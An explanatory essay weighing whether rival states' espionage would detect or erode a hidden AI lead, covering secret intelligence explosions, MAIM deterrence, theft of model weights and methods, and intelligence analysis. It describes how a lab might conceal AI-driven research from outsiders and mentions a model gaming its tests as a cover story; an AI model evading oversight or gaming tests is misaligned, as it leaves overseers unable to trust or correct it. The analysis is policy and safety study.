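# Espionage by Rival States as a Way of Detecting Covert AI Progress

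## Hidden leads in AI and the kinds of spying that could reveal them

Espionage is the collection of secret information, usually by a state's intelligence services. States have long spied on each other's weapons programmes, both to copy them and to learn how advanced they were. Spies now target advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for the same reasons. Most leading AI companies are American, Chinese companies are some months behind, and both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power.

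A *covert lead* is an advantage in AI capability that rivals do not know about. Spies could bring about its *detection*, meaning that a rival government learns, and comes to believe, that the lead exists and roughly how large it is. They could also cause its *erosion*, meaning that the lead shrinks because the rival has copied or stolen what produced it. A single theft can do both, and much of the disagreement about spying and AI comes from that overlap.

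### How a lead could stay out of sight

Outsiders usually start with hardware when they judge an AI project's progress. A leading model needs a data centre that satellites can photograph and a power supply that somebody has to build. But capability also depends on how efficiently a laboratory's methods turn computing power into performance, and satellites can't photograph those methods. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power has the same effect as a data centre ten times the size.

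Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the normal pace of these efficiency gains at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Suppose a laboratory used automated research, meaning AI research done mostly by AI systems with few people directing them, to make four years of such progress in one. It would end the year with a hundredfold gain and its rivals with a threefold one. In principle, this roughly thirtyfold difference could arise without any new buildings. Whether it could in practice is less certain, because experiments also use computing power, and a fixed stock of chips might slow the research.

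A 2025 forum post, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, considers how an intelligence explosion could be concealed. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capability rises far above the previous trend. If the explosion lasted only a few months, most of the data centre construction would be finished before it began. The data centres that serve chatbots to the public look much like those that would run internal research agents, so switching from one use to the other would not be visible. A handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, so fewer people would need to know.

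A company in this position might still give one outward clue, because it would own far more computing power than its public products seemed to need. To notice this, an outsider would have to know how much computing power each product uses and how many people use it. The company could make the comparison harder by selling small, cheap models that were still competitive and keeping most of its chips for research. It could also give an innocent reason for delaying a release, such as that the new model kept gaming its tests.

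The post's author still thinks a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, though they consider none of the objections to it decisive. Staff may leak information, and training may require contact with customers. Investors might have to supply roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, and they like to see products. Foreign intelligence services might find out anyway, which would weaken the case for secrecy.

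### Internal models ahead of public ones

In 2025 the same author wrote that AI companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Events in late 2026 made that claim out of date.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a group of business customers (Fox Business, *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). Five days later it announced that a different model, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, which had stood for some ninety years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training the stronger model since 28 August and set it to work on the problem on 1 September, two days before Astra's first customers got access. About 10,000 agents, which are copies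 of the model working in parallel, had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after they started. A data centre can't be built in four days, so the work must have run on existing machines.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirmed that the public could not use the model. It was still unreleased two months later. *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised at a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November that the model would come out soon.

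Google DeepMind did the same on 2 December, posting new results in number theory from an internal version of its Gemini 4 model, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The gap between internal and public models is therefore real. But these companies wanted their results known, and OpenAI kept quiet about its new model for only eleven days. A finding that a laboratory would rather keep to itself would be a better test of concealment.

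One hidden lead arose in cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was still publishing its work in that field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how a model had found attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. Neither attack endangered a system in use, but later findings did worry people. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in both cases while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

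This secret lasted longer. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) dated the private talks between the laboratories and the government to the summer and wrote that they stayed secret for months. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The secret then came out quickly. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publicly urged a move to newer encryption. A day later the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

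By 6 December, newspapers had reported that the weaknesses existed and that the latest encryption standards did not have them. VandeHei added that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. How the weaknesses worked stayed secret. Officials, journalists and the companies had disclosed that the weaknesses existed, so the episode is not evidence of what spies can do, and nobody has said publicly whether a foreign service knew earlier. It does show that the method behind a discovery can stay secret much longer than the discovery's existence.

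### What a spy could bring back

The easiest thing for a spy to obtain is the knowledge that a capability exists, because it fits in a sentence and people with no technical training can pass it on. This knowledge is mainly useful for detecting a lead, but it can also erode the lead somewhat, because a rival who knows that something is possible will look for it harder. OpenAI's own proof is an example. OpenAI said it began the effort after hearing a rumour, on 1 September, that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that news of the pair's work also led OpenAI to concentrate on "forcing", a part of the problem that most people had ignored. OpenAI replied that it saw none of their work before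 publication and that it had given its agents every version of the problem. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI learned part of the method along with the news.

*Plans and schedules* are a second kind of secret. They include the date on which a training run will finish, the share of computing power that a company has set aside for automated research, and what it has told its government. They would do little to help a rival build anything, but they may be the most useful secrets for detection, since a government that wants to respond to a lead has to know how big it will be and by when. Companies are no longer the only holders of such information. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from spring 2025, warned that Chinese hackers might come to know more about American internal models than American leaders did. By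 December 2026, according to VandeHei, the NSA was examining unreleased models and had sometimes slowed them. That should reduce the risk the article described, but it also means a foreign intelligence service could target the NSA as well as the companies.

*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that make training or running models cheaper or better. A person can carry them out in memory. Stealing them mostly helps a rival erode a lead. Aschenbrenner estimated in Situational Awareness that American laboratories' methods, if kept secret, might come to be worth ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He compared them to the strategies of quantitative trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's edge. A stolen method is harder to use as evidence of a lead, because the thief's engineers have to understand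 it and try it at scale before they can say how far ahead it has put the other side, and by then they have begun to catch up.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. They serve both purposes more fully than anything else on the list, because a rival that runs the stolen model can measure what it does without relying on a source's word, and also gains the capability for itself. Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of a model able to do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, because the thief could then start an explosion of its own. The Cipher Brief noted that a thief short of chips could also use the stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones through distillation. However, Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe behind them. A stolen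 copy also goes out of date. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model within days, so a thief who had taken the earlier version would have been behind within the week.

### Means of collection

A *human source* is a person with access who passes information to a foreign intelligence service, knowingly or not. An employee can deliver any of the four kinds of secret and can also explain what a document means. Services win people over with money, flattery or threats. A lawful job offer may also work. Situational Awareness raises the possibility of a Chinese laboratory paying $100 million to hire someone with all the secrets in their head. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to important secrets in 2024, though perhaps only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough.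 A laboratory that shared those details only with the people who needed them would leave recruiters far fewer people worth approaching.

Planting a device requires someone with access to the building, but that person doesn't have to be senior. A cleaner can plug in a USB stick carrying a keylogger, which records whatever the laptop's owner types. Some equipment doesn't have to touch the machine, because it picks up the electromagnetic signals or vibrations the machine gives off. These devices are good at capturing passwords and conversations, which can reveal plans, and they can also enable a larger theft over the network.

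Network intrusion, or *cyber espionage*, lets an intelligence service work from its own country. The most valuable target is not always the best guarded. The Cipher Brief recounts that in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems worked. Staff messages may reveal that a capability exists and when the next training run will start, and an intruder can read them without accessing the model weights. Stealing the weights requires moving a very large file out of a system whose owner may be watching for such a transfer.

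Spies can get past a laboratory's own defences through its suppliers. Aschenbrenner's examples from other industries include tampering with hardware before delivery, malicious code in routine software updates, and the theft of 110 million customers' financial details through a weakness in heating and ventilation systems. Customers see less than suppliers might. An ordinary user can test a released model thoroughly and collect its answers to train another, but a covert lead lies in what the company has not released. Firms with early access, such as those that received GPT-6 Astra first, are exceptions.

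Spies can also socialise with staff, which can cost no more than an evening out. Aschenbrenner complained that researchers discussed their work at San Francisco parties and that passers-by could read things through office windows. Gossip spreads quickly but becomes less accurate as it spreads. According to the rumour that reached OpenAI in September, two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had in fact settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The December rumour was that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, which it had not done. Both rumours were right that something important had happened, but they exaggerated it. This is a serious problem for detection because a government has to judge how large a lead is as well as whether it exists.

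Defenders can rate how well a laboratory protects its model weights on a scale published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. A laboratory at security level 1 can probably stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop professional hackers who take whatever is easy, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to withstand those states' top-priority operations. The scale covers only weights, so staff at a level 5 laboratory could still reveal in conversation that it had something worth protecting.

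### Three views of what spying would do

Some people expect spies to reveal a hidden lead early enough for the other side to respond. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival project that seems about to give one state AI dominance, depends on such early detection. Sceptics expect spies to miss the lead, or to report it to a government that misreads or disbelieves them. Others think spying matters mainly because it closes the lead, since an intelligence service that gets far enough inside a project to see an advantage will also steal what produced it.

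These camps disagree first about how deeply foreign intelligence services have penetrated the laboratories. If the services have barely got in, they will detect little and do little to erode the lead. If they are well inside, the dispute is over whether anyone in their own governments would understand and believe a report of a sudden jump in capability before the jump was over. It also matters whether a service can observe progress without stealing the technology. A service that collected only schedules and test results could warn its government and leave the lead intact, whereas one that took the model weights would greatly reduce the lead. Automated research could change the answer to each of these questions, because it would put more of a laboratory's secrets in its computers and fewer in the heads of its staff.

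## The case that spies would reveal a hidden lead

Some people expect spies to reveal a hidden lead because rival states badly want to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are and already employ spies to find out. They think the laboratories aren't secure enough to keep those spies out, and that even very fast AI progress would probably take months, long enough for news of it to reach a foreign government. On this view, a laboratory might hide how it got ahead, but it couldn't hide a large lead for long.

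### A threat that depends on spying

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends heavily on this reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that built superintelligence would either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Because either outcome would put them in danger, rivals would probably threaten to sabotage the project, for instance with cyberattacks, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it.

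The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists clear visibility of an incoming attack among the conditions that make the nuclear standoff work. MAIM requires more of observers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Khoja, explains that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of acting first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

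To threaten a rival's AI project, a state must learn that the project exists and recognise when it has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as one such line, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research that people do with AI's help. Satellite images can't show that change, so the state has to read the laboratory's messages or talk to its staff. To carry out the threat, it also needs to know where the work is running and when an attack would do the most damage.

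Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes, because a government that expected its project to stay hidden would have little reason to fear sabotage, however capable its rival was. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM could work even if the victim never learned who had attacked it. The attacker, however, would have to know that there was a project to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that agreed inspections will eventually supplement spying, but they expect deterrence to begin with what each state can do alone.

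### Why states would already be watching

A government's spies can take an interest in AI even if the government doesn't believe in superintelligence. People in intelligence "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development", Hendrycks and Khoja write, because collecting information on a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. This is one of the argument's better steps. A service that set out only to steal commercial secrets could still come across evidence of a large lead.

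A rival state's spies would know what to look for, because OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly what they hope to do. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on fitting a decade of research into a year or a month, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on turning a temporary lead into a lasting one. The spies would mainly need to find out whether the companies had started.

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* directs the intelligence agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security, working with the Department of Energy, two White House bodies and the government's centre for testing AI. The argument that spies would reveal a hidden lead therefore applies to a Chinese lead as well as to an American one.

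China's interest is just as clear. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. In September 2026 Chen published an article that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and could have written the article without secret information. But the article shows that Chen follows individual American models and thinks they matter.

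Some of the spying is publicly known. The security company Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to get the logins of AI policy experts (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). These experts are unlikely to have model weights, but they may well know what the laboratories have told the government, which is the kind of information a state needs to detect a hidden lead.

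IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, which found that foreign spies were targeting the leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The newspaper named Russia and Persian Gulf states alongside China. A laboratory would have to keep a secret from all of these countries, although a discovery by one would not automatically reach the others.

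Jason Ross Arnold criticizes MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, but considers it safe to assume that China has been monitoring progress at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Arnold questions how much such monitoring reveals.

### Getting past the laboratories' defences

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and believe that a well-resourced state could get at their information. They also argue that this is likely to last, because better protection would take time and effort, and a laboratory that put a lot of both into it would fall behind competitors that did not. In a close race, the laboratory with the most to hide may be the least willing to slow down to improve its security.

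In July 2026, a cybersecurity start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that if start-ups can break into laboratories within hours, a state could easily steal their secrets. The post is about theft, and a break-in through staff accounts doesn't prove that an intruder could steal a model's weights. But the incident gives some support to the idea that spies would reveal a hidden lead, because staff messages might be enough to detect one.

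The intruders also seem to be skilled. In early December US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used an AI tool called Artex that can automate attacks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the officials are right, a commercial laboratory probably could not count on keeping the same hackers out. The breach could also have exposed what the government knows about unreleased models, although the officials did not say that the hackers had found anything about AI.

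David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China combines hacking with human sources, academic partnerships and commercial investments (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). At another hearing, in July 2026, former officials said that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Witnesses who want Congress to do more have some reason to describe the threat in strong terms. Still, AI companies are acting as if the threat is serious. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). If that work succeeds, this part of the case will weaken.

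### Several chances to find out

A secret project stays hidden only if every method of detecting it fails. Two papers from the summer of 2026 apply this idea to AI, though both are about catching states that break an agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) looks at how inspectors could find hidden data centres. Satellites would still reveal most sites with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, but finding sites becomes intractable as they get smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The paper suggests that human sources and whistleblowers could help find sites that other methods miss, and that combining independent methods raises the odds of detection.

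To see how large that effect could be, suppose a service has five ways of learning about a secret project, each with a 30% chance of succeeding within a year. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the service has about an 83% chance of finding out. Independence is a generous assumption, because a laboratory that told only twenty people about its breakthrough would make recruitment, gossip and stolen messages all less likely to work. If the five methods always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection would be only 30%.

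Spies who know who owns the world's leading AI chips know which few companies to watch, and Epoch AI has identified the owners of most of those chips from public sources. This matters because finding data centers would not reveal a lead that came from better algorithms on known machines.

The other paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is more relevant to a lead gained without a new building, because it considers how to detect forbidden research. It suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, and checking financial records for signs of chip rentals or hiring. It also proposes sting operations, in which officers pretend to recruit for a secret project, and secure channels for whistleblowers. The paper compares these methods with those states have used to uncover covert programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A foreign service acting without an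 agreement couldn't openly interview a rival's scientists. It could still cultivate their friends or try to obtain the financial records, and a scientist worried about a project might approach the service unprompted.

### Enough time to notice

Espionage would not help if the lead appeared overnight. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, autonomous AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, though one of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

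The laboratory described earlier, which gains a thirtyfold lead in efficiency within a year, shows how much a lead could grow during a delay. If it pulled ahead at a steady rate, its methods would be about 2.4 times as efficient as its rivals' after three months and between five and six times as efficient after six months. A spy who reported after three months would describe a modest lead, with most of its growth still to come. If research kept accelerating instead, the early gap would be smaller and harder to notice, and more of the growth would come at the end.

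A single advance can happen faster than spies can report it. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result took 88 hours, and few intelligence services could have recruited someone, received a report and briefed a minister in that time. But a large lead would probably come from many advances, so a service that missed one would have another chance with the next.

### Delaney's version of the argument

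Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* combines these points in the most careful version of the case, with the United States leading and China watching. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney treats China as competent, with advanced espionage and analysis, and judges that American security probably won't stop it from following technical developments inside US projects. An intelligence explosion would be fast by historical standards, but Delaney expects it to be slow enough for China to detect and respond to, especially in its early stages. A very fast one might catch China off guard, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. In between, with progress spread over months to years, China would probably have time to act. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could deprive China of that time, but Delaney would find one surprising because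 progress so far has been fairly steady.

Delaney uses these claims to support the first of three premises about MAIM, which is that if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China ceases to be a great power. Delaney gives this about 70%. The second premise is that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives each of these about 60%, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the probability that MAIM will restrain AI development.

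The 70% measures how likely China is to expect disempowerment, which depends only partly on whether it detects a hidden lead. China might see an American lead and still trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. It might also come to fear superintelligence because of what American companies say in public, without having discovered any particular project. The 70% therefore can't be used as the chance that China would discover a hidden lead, for which Delaney gives no figure.

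Delaney also raises two difficulties. The first is that influential people in China seem more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and don't change their minds, China could be working on other designs when the American approach succeeds. This is a serious problem for detection, which requires a government to believe what its spies report, and Chen's article only partly answers it. Chen clearly takes the models seriously as hacking tools, but this falls far short of expecting them to become superintelligent. The second difficulty is that it is much easier for spies to report what a technology does now than for anyone to predict what it will lead to, so China could have an accurate picture of an American project and still not understand its significance.

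### What would follow if the argument is right

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* noted that there is less to gain from a secret project if spies can be relied on to find a hidden lead. To maintain secrecy, the project's owner would have to keep products off the market and share less among its own staff, and the rival would learn of the project anyway.

Reliable detection matters more under MAIM, because the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide their progress. Delaney notes that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, it might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly. If China's spies were good enough to detect a secret race, the United States would have to hold back or negotiate. If they were not, the threat of sabotage could push the most dangerous work into secrecy.

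Good spying would also reduce the danger of a surprise. In a response to the Action Plan, Oliver Guest of IAPS argued that with more warning, American leaders could plan better for whatever foreign developers produced. Guest cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which caught many policymakers off guard even though some open sources had pointed to its importance months earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a state more dangerous when it can't see how far its rival has got. Fearing that the rival might be about to succeed, it could attack too early or on the basis of a mistake. A state that could see its rival's progress could wait, and begin with a warning or a minor act of sabotage. But accurate intelligence could also prompt an attack if it showed the rival pulling far ahead.

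Arms control offers a precedent for protecting this kind of visibility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with them. Those provisions did not cover human spies. Delaney thinks any lasting standoff over superintelligence would need sound verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out in secret first.

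## The case that spies would miss a lead or misread it

Sceptics accept that rival states will spy on the leading laboratories, but doubt that the spies would report enough for a government to tell a large lead from a small one, or that the government would believe them in time. Much of this criticism dates from 2025 and responds to MAIM, which requires a state to recognise a dangerous AI project before it can sabotage it.

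### What states would measure

Governments can't measure a rival's AI progress directly, so they rely on proxies they can count. In an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Arnold calls computing power, chips and data centres the "big three" and doubts that they are enough. Better algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data could matter just as much. DeepSeek credited its surprise success in January 2025 partly to algorithms.

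Proxies can make a rival's AI progress look greater or smaller than it is. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The same analysts could overlook a powerful new architecture because it ran on chips they had already counted.

Sarah Kreps compares AI with nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear rivals could count each other's missiles, whereas AI progress is found in datasets, private code and company-owned computers. Yet she suggests that states could check on each other without intrusive inspections by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. These checks would show that a laboratory was busy, but not that it had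 found a better method.

This is a convincing argument against relying on satellites and sales records. It is weaker against spying, because a human source or an intruder can get access to the algorithms themselves, and it could even be a reason to spy more. The value of spying then depends largely on whether a spy who got inside could tell how big the lead was.

David Abecassis doubts that spies could judge a rival's AI progress accurately in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it work as an agent. A foreign intelligence service would share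 the developers' uncertainty, and would add to it by trying to interpret their opinions from a distance. This argument is strong for forecasts but weaker for current capabilities, because developers know how their current model performs on their own tests, and a spy could steal the results.

Arnold also thinks there are too many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models in 2025, some of them at several sites, and allied countries had more, such as Mistral in France. An intelligence service that couldn't cover them all might miss the one that pulled ahead. Arnold expects the United States to have the harder task, because Chinese laboratories have close ties to a government that can watch its own people with few restrictions. But Chinese companies publish many of their models. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that AI-assisted inspections could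 help once AI development no longer needed such large data centres, but Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Spies would probably have fewer laboratories to watch than the total number suggests, because a few known companies own most of the leading chips. Choosing whom to recruit inside those companies is harder, and a service might recruit someone on the wrong team. Arnold also worries that AI could progress faster than spies can track it, and that there is no clear line between watching a laboratory and stealing from it.

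### No clear threshold

A spy who stole the right test results would still need to know which result mattered. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman contrasts detecting advanced AI with detecting the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the explosion, which could settle whether a bomb had gone off. Rehman expects no such clear evidence when superintelligence arrives, or when AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest. Even people with access to the system might take a while to accept what it was, especially if it didn't resemble human intelligence.

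Abecassis adds that a project could advance in steps so small that no single one would justify a response. AI already speeds up AI research, and Abecassis expects the speed-up to grow smoothly, so there may be no particular week when a laboratory moves from AI-assisted research to research by AI alone.

Hendrycks disagreed in a comment under the article by Wildeford and Delaney, writing that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would probably need months and would be "discernible" to a rival. Both sides could be right. A well-placed insider would surely notice thousands of AIs doing research, but might not be able to name the day people stopped being necessary. The exact timing matters a great deal to a government that has promised to attack when its rival reaches that point, but hardly matters to one that only wants to know whether it is behind.

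Rehman had earlier criticised MAIM with two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their view that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for starting one. The three feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

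Mazarr's own forecast makes a missed lead look less dangerous. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of further work before many of the gains translate into power. Such gradual progress would not alarm rivals, but it would leave them time to correct a mistake. The danger would be greatest if capability jumped suddenly, which Mazarr thinks unlikely.

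### From a source to a decision

A foreign intelligence service might have one recruit on the staff of a laboratory whose AI systems have begun to do nearly all its research. The recruit needs access to that news, and a case officer, who recruits and runs such sources, has to recognise why it matters. The message then has to reach headquarters, where analysts must check it. Finally, leaders have to believe it and act. If each of these six steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

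More recruits would help, but only up to a point. With five, the chance that at least one report reached headquarters would be 97%. But the same analysts and leaders would handle every report, so the chance of a response would be about 50%, and adding recruits could never raise it above 51%. These percentages are invented, and several reports might be easier to check and believe than one. Still, the calculation shows how a state with plenty of spies could fail to respond to a lead.

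*Access* depends partly on how many people know the secret and partly on why they might share it. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at RAND, writes in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI (*Espionage in Our AI Future*, 2026). Some care little about which country wins, because they fear what AI could do to everyone. An officer might persuade them by promising that their information would make AI safer. Such researchers may be easier to recruit than weapons scientists who believe in their work.

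Mulligan sees a serious gap in *recognition*. Case officers know to pass on anything about terrorism or the Chinese military, and headquarters sends them questions on more specialised subjects, but those questions help only when headquarters knows what to ask. An officer who comes across important AI information without a matching question won't recognise its value or report it. Mulligan doubts that officers would notice talk of recurrent neural networks, or of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. News of a covert lead could sound even duller, for instance that a change to the training code had cut the cost of a run by two-thirds.

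Mulligan would give every case officer basic training in AI and an up-to-date list of what analysts want to know, and leave the technical details to headquarters. Some agencies may already have fixed this problem, since the training would be fairly cheap and the article covers what agencies should do rather than what they do now. The problem is different in cyber espionage, where specialists at home can read a laboratory's stolen messages themselves but have to find the important sentence among millions.

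*Transmission* can fail because contact between a source and an officer is dangerous. With AI, a security service can search camera footage from long before and after a suspected meeting and pick out faces and habits that human watchers would miss. A source who is caught can expect prison at best. Mulligan therefore expects officers to keep using old methods such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves an object for another to collect later. A dead drop is secure, but it doesn't let the officer ask what the source meant. Details can also be lost when a report is summarised for people who know less about AI. For example, "The model now designs and runs its own experiments" could become "the company uses AI in its research", which was already known.

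### Fabrication, deception and hype

*Checking* a report begins with asking whether the source made it up. Sources may do so because they have lost their access, want more money or secretly work for the other side. Mulligan warns that AI makes fabrication easier to do and harder to detect. A source could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the organisation and copies of their own past reports, and get back plausible stories to sell. Forging convincing documents and photographs used to require an intelligence agency's help, but anyone can now do it with widely available software. Even an official who never had access, but who has a suitable job title and needs money, could have a model write the reports for a whole career as a spy.

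Intelligence services can use AI against fabricators too. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy from their faces and gaze, although only in a laboratory. Mulligan also suggests using drones to confirm that sources work where they claim to. Neither method would reveal that an honest source had passed on a false rumour.

The watched state may also deceive spies deliberately. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Under MAIM this would be rational, because a project that looks weak is less likely to attract sabotage. AI could produce such deception in bulk. Mulligan imagines a state that fakes ten phone calls for every genuine call of intelligence value. Intercepts alone would then be useless or worse, but a human source who knew which calls were real could sort them. This is one reason Mulligan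 expects AI to make human spies more valuable, despite these warnings.

A true report can sound like hype. In late 2022, Chinese researchers said that fairly basic quantum computers could in theory break the encryption that protects messages and satellite signals. Some experts were sceptical, but the claim raised fears that China had overtaken the United States, according to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called SciFy to develop AI tools that judge whether such claims are feasible. In the first trial, teams had 48 hours to assess claims about materials, and their tools reached "moderate" agreement with human experts. One developer recalled that the experts changed their assessments 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis. A second trial covered claims about AI.

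These tools could help analysts dismiss an impossible claim. They would be less useful for finding out whether a rival had secretly done something possible, because they gather and weigh available evidence, and a covert lead leaves little. AI companies' publicity also makes spies' reports harder to judge. A report that a laboratory was about to do ten years of research in one year would sound much like Sam Altman's public remarks, and analysts who had learned to discount those remarks might discount the report too.

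### How far a report should change a government's mind

Simple arithmetic shows how much a government should believe a single report. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a rival has a covert lead. If the lead is real, a source will report it 60% of the time. If there is no lead, the source will wrongly report one 10% of the time.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a real lead, and the source would report it in 30 of them. The other 950 would involve no lead, but the source would wrongly report a lead in 95 of them. Of the 125 reports, 30 would be right, so one report raises the chance of a lead from 5% to 24%. A second report, from an independent source with the same record, would raise the chance to about 65%.

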